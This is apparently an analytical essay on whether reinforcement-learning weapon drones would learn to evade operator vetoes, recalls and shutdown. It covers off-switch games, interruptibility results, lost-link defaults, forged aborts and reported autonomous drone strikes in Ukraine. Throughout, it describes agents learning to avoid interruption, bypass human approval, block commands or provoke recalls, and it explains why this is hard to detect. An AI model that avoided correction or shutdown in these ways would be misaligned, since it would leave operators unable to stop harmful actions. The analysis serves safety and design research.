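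A further result makes it risky to assume that policy-gradient methods simply maximise reward. Langlois and Everitt tested agents on three levers paying 1, 0 and −1, with a supervisor who made each agent pull the levers it favoured least. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa kept choosing the best lever and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose the worst lever most of the time and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, the original policy-gradient method, split its choices about evenly between the top two levers and averaged −0.54. It neither ignored the supervisor nor exploited the overrides, and Langlois and Everitt left explaining its behaviour exactly to future work.

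Still, the lever problem lasts a single step, so the agent has no earlier chance to avoid the supervisor, whereas the drone does. PPO credits the drone's choice to fly straight or evade with the reward that followed, including in vetoed runs, so evading gets more credit, as it did under Sarsa. Unless the developers change how the algorithm handles interrupted runs, PPO should learn to evade whenever qR > c and it tries evasion often enough. No theorem covers this, but the reasoning is short and A2C's behaviour fits it.

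Two obvious changes to training are not quite enough to keep an agent from learning to avoid interruption. Developers might pause learning during an interruption, but Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, point out that if the pause in effect ends the run, the run still earns less in total than one that nobody stopped. The agent can learn to avoid interruption without knowing that a stop button exists, if it happens on something that makes its runs longer. Developers might instead discard every interrupted run. This works in the drone example, because the remaining straight flights all earn 10, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias of its own. If operators mostly abort attacks that are about to go wrong, the remaining runs will make reckless approaches look better than they are. Other training methods aim to make the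 agent accept overrides, which changes what the reward is for.

More recently, Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rebuilt the grids in text for language models and trained some models with GRPO, a relative of PPO. They left the off-switch grid out of training, so their experiment doesn't show whether this family of algorithms learns to avoid interruption. They did test models on that grid without further training, and a version of Qwen3 got a high safety score. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect and had walked into it on purpose. An agent can therefore pass this test without having learned anything about interruptions, and the same could be true of a drone that leaves its off switch alone in a trial.

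### Swarms

When several agents learn at once, even Q-learning agents can develop an incentive to avoid interruptions, because each agent learns from what happens to the others. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in front, often takes over his car and brakes. Bob, behind him, never takes over his. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close. Adam still has full control of his car, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to tailgate.

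The same thing could happen to a pair of drones. Say one drone distracts the radar while the other strikes, and the strike earns 10 points only if the distraction goes ahead. The operator vetoes the distraction one time in five, so the striking drone averages 8 points. It observes only that the attack sometimes fails. If it could take up a position that keeps the operator from issuing the veto, at a loss of 1 point, it would average 9 and would learn to block a command addressed to the other drone. Q-learning's maximum does not prevent this, because it is taken over the striking drone's own actions, not its partner's.

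El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that interruptions don't affect what a group of agents learns if every agent sees what all the others did and learns a value for each combination of actions, using an update rule such as Q-learning's and enough exploration. They also prove that this guarantee fails if each agent learns only about its own actions, even in a game with two agents, two actions and a single state. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. Ten drones with five actions each have nearly ten million combinations to evaluate in every state, so developers of large groups often let each agent learn alone.

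For agents that learn independently, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a signal at every step that shows whether any agent in the group was interrupted, so that all of them can leave that step out of their learning. They prove that this restores the guarantee and that, in their set-up, it avoids the bias that discarding data can cause. A simulator could easily supply this signal, but drones that kept learning in service would have to receive it over the same radio links that an enemy is trying to jam. The proofs also assume that the agents store their value estimates in tables. The researchers leave neural networks to later work and warn that a network might learn too much from the situations that interruptions push agents into.

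## Would a weapon that is unsure of its objective accept a veto?

An algorithm that leaves vetoes out of its estimates gives a drone no reason to evade or obey them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way to give a robot a reason to obey. Their robot is unsure how much good its action would do, and it treats the human's decision to allow or veto the action as evidence. A veto suggests that the action would have done harm, so a robot rewarded for the good it does benefits from the veto.

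### The off-switch game

The game has a robot, a human and one possible action. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Both players act to maximize the value the human receives.

The robot moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

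| Robot's move | If the human would stop it | If the human would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Proposes and waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U. A robot that doesn't ask gets the better of acting and switching off, so its incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. The robot gains by waiting when Δ is positive.

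Theorem 1 covers a rational human, who allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because waiting keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0. Δ stays positive even if the robot is nearly sure its action is good, although it shrinks as the robot's confidence grows.

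Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain of U, as a drone with a fixed mission reward is. Such a robot loses nothing by waiting for a rational human, who would make the same choice. If the human might choose wrongly, the robot does better by not asking.

### The drone with an uncertain objective

Suppose that destroying the site is worth 10 points in four cases out of five. In the fifth it is worth −30, perhaps because the site is a decoy beside an occupied building, and the drone cannot tell the cases apart. Attacking without waiting for the operator averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. A perfect operator allows the good attacks and vetoes the bad ones, which score 0, so waiting averages 0.8 × 10 = 8, and Δ is 8 − 2 = 6.

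The drone with the fixed mission reward faces the same vetoes, but it scores 10 for attacking and 8 for waiting, so its Δ is −2. A veto denies this drone 10 points, whereas it spares the uncertain drone a loss of 30. If the fixed-reward drone bypasses its operator, its score rises by 2, but the real value of its missions falls from 8 to 2.

### Operators who make mistakes

Real operators get some decisions wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allowed for this, but only for one pattern of mistakes and for beliefs that follow a normal distribution. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both restrictions. They treat a human who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences, and they show that the robot's best move depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average worth if good, its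 average worth if bad, and the human's chance of answering correctly in each case. Waiting is worth

P(good) × P(right answer if good) × average worth if good + P(bad) × P(wrong answer if bad) × average worth if bad

This is the version in their proof. The printed theorem has the chance of a right answer in the last term, which looks like a misprint.

If the drone's operator errs at the same rate e on good and bad attacks, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 6e, or 8 − 14e. Attacking without asking is worth 2, so the drone gains by deferring as long as e is below about 0.43, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

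The two kinds of mistake have different effects, though. An operator who is too hurried to look and approves everything makes waiting worth exactly 2, so the drone gains nothing by asking, and even a slight delay makes it better to attack without asking. Waiting is worth less than 2 if the operator stops every bad attack but also more than three-quarters of the good ones, so the drone has an incentive to evade that operator even though they never allow a wrongful attack.

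Another way to model mistakes is to assume that people make fewer of them when more is at stake, where β measures how erratic people are. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact limit for a robot whose beliefs are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², which defers only if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). The drone's beliefs have a mean of 2 and a variance of 256, and a normal distribution with those values gives a limit of β = 64. At that level the operator would veto 46% of the good attacks and allow 38% of the bad ones, so in this model too the drone would defer to an operator who is close to guessing.

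Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Under their theory, the robot obeys as long as it rates the human's judgment highly enough. That is sensible for the car, but in an armed force, judging an operator's competence is the commander's job. A drone that made this judgment itself could ignore an abort order from someone with full authority to give it.

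### Operators who answer late

The theorem assumes that the drone loses no points by waiting. If waiting loses it k points, the drone defers only when 14e + k is less than 6, where e is the operator's error rate. It therefore defers to a perfect operator only if the delay loses it fewer than 6 points, and to an operator who errs one time in ten only if the delay loses it fewer than 4.6.

The usual risk of delay is that the target gets away. If that happens with probability d, waiting for a perfect operator is worth 8(1 − d), so the drone still waits unless it thinks the target is more than 75% likely to escape. An operator would often have time to answer about a fixed site, but if a ship's gun waits while a missile approaches, the ship could be lost. Wängberg and colleagues make a similar point about share trading in milliseconds, where people cannot process the data fast enough to choose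 well.

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider a robot that must ask the human repeatedly. The burden of asking adds up, so the robot's best plan is usually to ask about some actions and take others without asking, while still shutting down if the human tells it to. A drone that followed this plan would itself have moved its operator from in the loop, approving each action, to on the loop, supervising with the power to stop it.

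They also show that the theorem fails for longer games. In one example, the game has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one harmful and one useful. The robot proposes the harmful action in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that this action is bad, but the other might be good, and 99 rounds remain. It therefore stays on, does nothing for a round and then proposes the other action.

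A drone could treat a recall the same way, as evidence that the last target was a bad one but not that the next three are. Freedman and Gleave fix the game by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the robot down. A human who could have chosen "wait" but chooses shutdown must think the robot has nothing else worth doing. By the same logic, a drone whose operator has both a veto and a recall has more reason to obey the recall. This is an inference from their game, and it holds only if the drone's model of the operator includes reasons for a recall that the drone cannot observe, such as a ceasefire.

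Freedman and Gleave add that their disobedient robots usually pause or ask for more information and seldom carry out the action the human refused. That is somewhat reassuring, though an armed drone that circles after a recall instead of attacking has still failed to return.

### Operators who see less than the drone

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth. In combat, the drone's camera may show things that the operator's screen does not, while the operator may know of a truce or a friendly patrol. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each player only part of the information.

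In the paper's main example, an AI assistant has code meant to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are as follows.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

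If the assistant always asks, the human decides without knowing the type of code. Running it averages −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the human refuses on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0, and the pair averages 1. They do better if the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, since the worst result with legacy code is −1. The human's answers stay the same, and the average rises to 7/4. Although both players are rational and want the same thing, their best plan bypasses the human half the time. A drone in a similar position could score highest by attacking without asking whenever its own observations suggested that a mistake would do little harm.

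Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring can be optimal if the human knows everything the robot knows, and that never deferring can be optimal if the robot knows everything the human knows. So if armed forces give a drone all their intelligence to help it choose better targets, they also weaken its reason to defer.

Between these extremes, a better-informed human or better communication can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the whole number, the best plan is to ask about only one of the two types of code. The pair can then run the code in every combination of code and version except the worst, but only if the assistant acts without asking on the other type. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which one extra message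 from the robot changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. If the robot can send everything it observes, always waiting is optimal again, but a drone on a weak radio link can't send that much.

They don't know how often such cases arise outside their examples, and their game has only one round, assumes a rational human, and assumes that consulting the human carries no penalty. One can also fairly object to calling this a failure, since the plan that bypasses the human by definition gives the human the highest payoff. They answer that a payoff function may leave out some of what people want. Weapons are a clear case, because a government may want a person to decide on each attack even if the average result is slightly worse.

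Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a way to secure deference without relying on uncertainty. He splits the reward into five strictly ranked parts, placing deference to the human and preserving access to the off switch above the task. He claims to prove that such an agent defers in the one-round game even when each side has only partial information. The robot then defers because deference outranks the task, whatever it thinks of the human's judgment.

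### When the designer gets the beliefs wrong

The drone defers in these examples because someone gave it the right beliefs. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider theory behind the off-switch game, a robot infers what a human wants from what the human does.

Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which value is correct, and the robot receives the human's recommendation before acting. In one game in ten, the robot's reward function contains a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because 2 and 54 are both greater than 1. It therefore loses 50 points in 5% of all games, which lowers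 the average score by 2.5. No game scores more than 2, so the average is negative however well the human plays.

A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to follow it, since the faulty robot still expects to gain by carrying on. Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down whenever it is told to. The human can now recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that ignores the advice, which raises the average to 0.9. But if there is a route where the shutdown button doesn't work, the faulty robot takes it, and the average is negative again. The locked trigger discussed earlier has the same weakness.

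In the running example, the equivalent mistake would be to enter the 30-point loss as a gain. Every attack would then look worthwhile to the drone, and it would treat each veto as an operator's error. An omission seems more likely than a wrong sign. If the designers never allowed for an air-defence site being the wrong target, the drone is certain of its objective, and Corollary 1 applies.

Designers also need a model of the operator. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a result that a robot can learn nothing about what people want from their actions unless it assumes something about how they err. A critic of Freedman and Gleave's post argued that human error does little damage if the robot knows exactly how people err, and that the trouble comes from a wrong model of those errors. The reply agreed that the problem is severe and said that nobody could eliminate it completely. For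 a weapon, the model would have to cover operators who are tired, frightened or badly briefed.

Carey accepts the theorems but says they are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He recommends a small, simple, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system even when the rest is badly wrong, and a reward that gives the robot no reason to remove the module. He thinks a robot with an uncertain objective could include such a module. This combination is sound for a weapon because the module enforces the abort and the uncertainty reduces the incentive to work around it.

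### Learning enough to stop deferring

Even a drone with correct beliefs defers less as it learns. Suppose its operator errs one time in ten, and better sensors raise p, the probability it assigns to a particular attack being good. Waiting is worth 12p − 3 and attacking at once is worth 40p − 30, so attacking is better once p passes about 0.964. At the original p of 0.8, waiting is better if the operator's error rate is below about 43%, but at 0.98 the rate must be below about 6%.

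A customer would want some of this, since a drone that is 98% sure may well be right more often than its operator. The danger is when the drone is confident but wrong, which is what the veto is for.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a related gap in their model, which makes the human the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with other sources may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. A drone that could resolve its uncertainty with a closer look might have a reason to avoid an early veto.

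However, watching the operator does not always remove the doubt. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if the human's action is the best choice under two different goals, a robot that observes it may never be certain which goal is the true one, no matter how rational the human is. For example, an approved strike on a radar fits both "destroy air defences" and "destroy anything that transmits".

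A designer could also keep the drone artificially unsure of its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens a robot's incentive to defer but lowers the value it produces, which is highest when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, which is large for a drone.

### Has anyone trained a weapon this way?

This work consists of proofs, calculations and small invented games, and none of it involved training a weapon or anything resembling one. Agrawal and colleagues reviewed the research on off switches in 2026 and listed theory, gridworlds and tests of language models, but no weapons.

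Their own result suggests that a group of such drones would need separate study. In their example, two AI agents each control an advertising campaign under one manager, with a shared budget. Each agent would wait for approval if the other were switched off. But each expects its own campaign to do well and the other's to lose money. If one agent waits, the manager might run only the other's campaign, so both launch without asking. The problem disappears when the value of taking both actions equals the sum of their separate values. Two drones attacking the same air-defence site would not meet that condition, because the second strike is worth little if the first succeeds.

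A simple version of the experiment looks feasible in a simulator, though this is an inference from the game. The developer would draw each attack's true worth at random, hide it from the drone, show it to a simulated operator and reward the drone with that amount. A drone trained with PPO should then learn to wait, since waiting earns 8 rather than 2. The drone would be uncertain only because its observations leave out the true worth.

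The drone would learn to wait for approval only if the simulated operator vetoed attacks because they were bad. If the operator vetoed one in five at random, the average reward for waiting would be 1.6, and the drone would learn to attack without asking. After the developers froze the policy, the drone would also keep deferring to its real operators as much as the simulated one had deserved, even if the real ones were much better or worse.

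## What happens when the weapon loses contact with its operator?

A drone that has learned to wait for its operator's answer still needs a default behavior for when the link is lost and no answer can arrive. That default also affects whether training rewards the drone for avoiding contact.

A veto works only if it reaches the weapon. Suppose the operator would veto one attack in five, an enemy jams communications on half of all sorties, and the weapon continues by default when it loses contact. Half of the vetoes then never arrive, so a tenth of all sorties strike targets that the operator would have refused.

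The link also has to work at the right moment. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, that stretch lasts 18 seconds. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that with this kind of guidance, an operator picks the target and the software stays locked on to it even if jamming cuts the link. In those last seconds, the drone continues its attack by default. The operator could refuse the target earlier, but can no longer abort the attack if, say, a bus pulls up beside it.

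### How the default sets the incentive

If a drone that loses contact continues its mission by default, the earlier arithmetic holds. The drone averages 8 points in contact and 10 out of contact, or 9 if it avoided contact on purpose. If it returns by default, it never attacks while out of contact, so it scores 0, or −1 if it avoided contact on purpose. The mission reward is the same in both cases, but avoiding contact raises the drone's score under the first default and lowers it under the second.

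Other defaults let a silent drone attack some of the time. Write x for the chance that a drone that has deliberately broken contact still destroys its site. It averages xR − c, which is more than it would get by staying in contact when

x > 1 − q + c/R

In the example the right-hand side is 0.9, so the default removes the incentive if it prevents more than one silent attack in ten. If the drone loses nothing by going silent, the default has to prevent more than one in five. The default also has to prevent more attacks where vetoes are common. Near homes, where the operator refused 40% of attacks in the earlier version of the example, x must be no higher than 0.7.

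The simulator's lost-contact default shapes the policy, and it may differ from the one a commander sets before launch. A frozen policy trained under "continue" may have learned to avoid contact. If so, it would keep doing this after a commander switched the default to "return", and the drone would repeatedly lose its link and come home. A policy trained under "return" should have learned to stay in contact, and it would still do so in the field under either setting. This is an inference from how training works, not a tested result.

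### The military price of returning

If the drone returns by default when it loses contact, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link. Without jamming, 100 sorties in the example produce 80 strikes, all of them approved. Jamming half of the sorties sends 50 drones home and reduces the strikes to 40. The default also rewards routes with good radio reception, which may be the routes where enemy radar can detect the drone.

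Heavy jamming is the main military argument for autonomy. Hindustan Times reports that both armies in Ukraine jam so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. A drone without a control link has no link to jam, and one that sends no signals doesn't reveal its operator's position. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module from $150 and claims that it raises hit rates two to five times. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, and that a human makes the decision to use it.

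Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevented direct control. It also reported that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose the targets.

Militaries can resist jamming without giving up the veto. Russia has used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam, and mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. Both keep the operator connected, although a cable limits how far a drone can fly and a mesh needs other drones within range.

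### Two cases in which people removed the link

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, disclosed a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link around mid-2024, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* adds that the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes before switching to full autonomy. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all". The operators had no video and could not intervene.

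The evidence for this test is thin. The press accounts trace back to what Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist*, and HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* notes that he did not oversee the test himself. No recording of the attacks exists. The unit later sent piloted drones to look, found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck, and concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Its defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and Kokhanovskyy said this was why nobody had used the technology more widely.

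The second case has physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine. It was heading for a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line, missed, and exploded beside an apartment building where people were sheltering. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators found that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones that investigators examined had cameras and a small Nvidia computer, but no antenna for reaching an operator. The computer's memory was not encrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code showing what the drone had learned to recognise. They believe people sent the drone to the petrol station and that it chose the propane tanks there by itself.

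A missing antenna does not prove that a drone chose its own target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. The code is better evidence, but the public learned of it from Ukrainian officials, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed the finding. Meduza notes that the Times showed wreckage from two other drones but not from the one that killed the three people. Nvidia identified its module from the newspaper's photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. That identification confirms the hardware but not how the drone used it. This group of drones probably flew without operators, but it is less certain what the software in the fatal one did.

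Neither case shows an agent evading control, because people decided before launch that the drones would fly without a link, which left no veto to evade. The accounts describe software that recognises objects in images, and such software can choose a target without having learned anything about operators. None of them describes training with a mission reward. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* similarly describes the two cases as people handing over parts of targeting rather than AI adapting on the battlefield.

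Later reports have not changed this. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) discussed both cases in November and warned that learning systems can exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, but he gave no example of this from either case. A former defence minister cited by Meduza said Ukraine has also been testing drones in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody had reported deaths from those tests by late August.

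### Between continuing and returning

Designers can choose a default between these two. The table compares five defaults when the enemy jams half of 100 sorties. Half of the sites are again near homes, and the operator refuses attacks only there. The table also assumes that contact returns in time for half of the drones that loiter, and that a time limit gives half of the jammed drones enough time to attack. The last column gives the average score of a drone that breaks contact on purpose. A drone that stays in contact scores 8 on average.

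| Lost-link default | Strikes the operator would approve | Strikes the operator would veto | Score for deliberate silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 80 | 10 | 9 |
| Return or disarm | 40 | 0 | −1 |
| Loiter, and ask again if contact returns | 60 | 0 | 7 at most |
| Continue for a limited time, then return | 60 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue only away from homes | 65 | 0 | 4 |

Loitering saves some jammed missions without rewarding silence, because the drone must still ask the operator before attacking once contact returns. However, loitering uses fuel and exposes the drone to enemy fire. The requirement to ask is essential because if the drone may instead attack after a set wait, only discounting reduces what it gains by going silent. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an 11-step wait is enough to remove the incentive, but without discounting no wait is long enough.

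A time limit halves the number of unwanted strikes but does not remove the drone's incentive to break contact. The drone cannot choose when jamming starts, so the limit often runs out before it reaches the site. But a drone that breaks contact on purpose can do so just before the attack and strike before the limit expires. The limit is more useful against a missed recall. If the drone has three sites to attack and time for only one before the limit expires, being out of contact gains it at most one more strike instead of three.

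Geographic limits do best in the table because they allow a drone that has lost contact to attack only where the operator would have approved it. Near homes, a drone out of contact scores −1 instead of the 6 it would average in contact, and elsewhere it scores 9 instead of 10. These scores depend on a map that predicts vetoes perfectly, but a real map goes out of date when families flee to a warehouse or a ceasefire begins. The drone also has to determine its position, and the enemy may be jamming satellite navigation when contact is lost.

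Disarming gives the same scores as returning. It suits a munition that cannot land safely, but the owner loses the weapon and the enemy may recover it. Several Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and investigators learned much of what they know from the remains.

### Getting permission back

If a weapon gives up permission to attack by default when it loses contact, it also needs a rule for regaining that permission. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes one in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. He imagines a loitering munition that loses its data link and satellite navigation and correctly gives up permission to attack. The link then returns briefly. If the software restores full permission as soon as one reading improves, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and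 off.

Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The weapon should lose a permission as soon as a required condition fails, and regain it only after good readings have lasted for some time, an independent sensor has confirmed them, or the operator has given fresh approval. Engineers use the same idea, called hysteresis, to stop a thermostat from switching rapidly on and off near its set temperature. Oktenli would also tie each restored permission to the evidence behind it, so that the permission lapses if the target track or the software version changes before the weapon fires. The waiting period would vary, since a gun defending a ship from mass attack cannot wait as long as a munition flying near civilians.

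He considers the objection that an enemy will jam constantly to create a safe area. He replies that a weapon without permission to attack can still navigate, follow a target, relay data or go home, and that some classes of target could stay open to attack if several onboard sensors agree. That makes the safe area smaller but doesn't remove it, as the 40 strikes left under the return default show. The proposal is only a design argument, and the essay reports no trial of it.

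The rule for restoring permission also matters for learned avoidance, although Oktenli does not discuss this. If a drone can break contact while a veto is on its way and regain permission as soon as it reconnects, it averages 9 points, as it would under the continue default. If it needs fresh approval after every loss of contact, it averages 7, because the operator can refuse the attack when the link returns. Of the ways to restore permission that Oktenli lists, only fresh approval removes the advantage of breaking contact, because a drone can have perfect sensor readings and still have missed a veto.

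### Forged recalls

An enemy who can imitate the operator could send a drone home with one false recall. Unlike jamming, this would work even if the drone were set to continue its mission after losing contact. A weapon therefore has to check that a command is genuine. Usually, the console and the weapon share a secret key. The console uses the key to compute a short code from each message, and the weapon repeats the calculation and compares the results. A counter in the message stops an enemy from recording an old recall and sending it again.

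With such a check, a weapon will sometimes rightly reject a stop command. It will also reject some genuine ones, because interference can damage a message and an officer with the authority to stop an attack may not have the key.

Whether a weapon should obey an unverified abort depends on how likely the abort is to be forged. In the earlier version of the example, a good attack was worth 10 points and a bad one −30. Obeying a forged abort then loses 10 points and ignoring a genuine one loses 30, so obeying is better as long as fewer than three in four unverified aborts are forgeries. But if the weapon always obeyed, an enemy who discovered this would send a false abort on every sortie, and nearly all unverified aborts would then be forgeries. A compromise is for the weapon to loiter after an unverified abort and ask the operator to repeat it. A forgery then delays the mission without ending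 it, unless the enemy also jams the reply.

A separate program that earns no reward should check whether an abort is genuine. Who does the checking matters more than which rule the check follows. If developers put forged aborts in the simulator and let the learned policy classify them as real or forged, the mission reward gives the policy 10 points whenever it rejects an abort and destroys the site. It gets those points even if the abort was genuine, so training favours rejecting every abort. The separate program should also record each result, so that investigators could tell a command that failed the check from one that the policy ignored. This argument about where the check belongs is an inference from the arithmetic, and it doesn't cover how strong the code should be.

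### Why learned avoidance would be hard to detect

Flying low, keeping hills between itself and the enemy, and sending no signals are sound tactics for a drone, but one that has learned to avoid its operator might do the same. The Zaporizhzhia group flew in radio silence because its makers had left out the antennas. If a drone has a working radio, its silence could result from jamming, orders, a route that hides it from radar, or a learned habit of evading vetoes.

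Investigators would need many flights to see whether a weapon loses contact more often when a veto is likely. Suppose it loses contact on 20% of flights where a veto is unlikely and on 30% where one is likely. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 300 flights of each kind to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The difference could also arise without the weapon evading a veto, since operators may veto more attacks in towns, where buildings block radio signals.

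Developers can use a simulator to tell the two explanations apart. They can keep the terrain, radar and radio reception fixed, and change only something that affects how likely a veto is, such as whether the buildings near the site are homes or empty sheds. A frozen policy that is only avoiding radar should fly the same route in both cases. If it loses contact more often when the buildings are homes, it has probably learned to avoid vetoes. The test can miss veto avoidance that depends on a cue the developers didn't think to change.

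After a real strike, investigators may have little evidence to examine. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that nobody can verify what drones saw on jammed missions. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky to find unencrypted computers with readable lists of targets. But if a weapon had learned to prefer poor reception, a target list would not show it. Investigators would have to recover the weapon's neural network and run it in a simulator to find that preference.

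## Can the reward be designed so that obeying a recall pays?

A drone that returns home when it loses its link gains nothing by breaking contact, but an enemy can then stop it with a jammer. Designers can also change the reward so that obeying scores at least as much as evading. Withholding the 10 points whenever the operator has refused comes close to this, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but the simulator must compute what the operator would have decided when the drone prevented an answer. Other designs change the reward the drone receives when someone stops it, or how the stop affects training.

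Suppose the operator's command is a recall that comes on one mission in five, and the drone has one site to attack. An obedient drone still averages 8 points, and a drone that evades the recall at a loss of 1 point still averages 9.

### Credit for an obeyed recall

The obvious change is to pay the drone a points each time it obeys a recall. Obeying then averages

8 + 0.2a

and evasion stops paying at a = 5. That figure assumes the drone can't tell which missions will end in a recall. If it can see a particular recall coming, evading is worth 9 points on that mission, so the credit has to be above 9. If it can ignore the command without losing anything, the credit has to be above 10.

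Above 10, though, a recall is worth more than the site. A drone that could provoke a recall at no cost would then score more by getting itself recalled than by finishing the mission. If provoking a recall loses the drone d points, a workable credit lies in the range

R − c/q < a < R + d/(1 − q)

where R is the reward for the site, c the loss from evading and q the chance of a recall. With d = 0 the range runs from 5 to 10. It disappears when ignoring the command is free, because both ends are then 10. So a credit needs help from something that makes ignoring the command costly or impossible.

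A fixed credit also suits only one kind of mission. A credit of 9.5 is far too small for a drone with three sites left, which loses 30 points when it turns back. It is too large for a drone with a damaged sensor and an even chance of hitting its one site, whose expected reward for carrying on is only 5 points. That drone would behave well until its mission started going badly, then try to get itself recalled.

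Carey worked through an extreme case in which a robot gets a large reward for shutting down. The robot then shuts down whether its reward function is faulty or correct, and the human gains nothing from the game. Riedl and Harrison write in *Enter the Matrix* that the right size for the reward is hard to calculate and that designers must also attach the reward to the right states.

Some researchers would use this attraction by giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down and making useful work the way to achieve it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that such an agent might misbehave on purpose to get shut down. The objection is more serious for an armed drone, because threatening the wrong target would be one of the fastest ways to get recalled.

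### Compensation for what the recall takes away

The credit would fit every mission if it always equalled the expected reward lost to the recall. Stuart Armstrong proposed this in 2010 under the name utility indifference. An agent that shuts down receives whatever reward it would have expected from carrying on. A recalled drone would get 10 points if it had one site left to hit, 30 if it had three, and 5 if it had an even chance of hitting one. In the running example, obeying averages 10 points (8 + 0.2 × 10), against 9 for evading, and the drone gains nothing by provoking a recall.

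But ignoring the recall also averages 10, so small differences decide what the drone does. Carey shows this with a simple example in which a robot gets the compensation only if it reaches the place where the shutdown button works. The robot goes there and accepts shutdown if avoiding the place would lose it a little reward, but avoids it if doing so would gain a little, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts. For a drone, the small gain could come from a route that hides it from radar and also blocks its radio. If that route adds even 0.1 points, avoiding contact averages 10.1, so the drone avoids contact.

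Carey also considered raising the compensation to match what the robot could earn by avoiding shutdown. The robot is then indifferent, and nothing determines which option it picks. A designer could let the human decide in every such case, but the robot would then defer to the human whenever its actions could change the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine.

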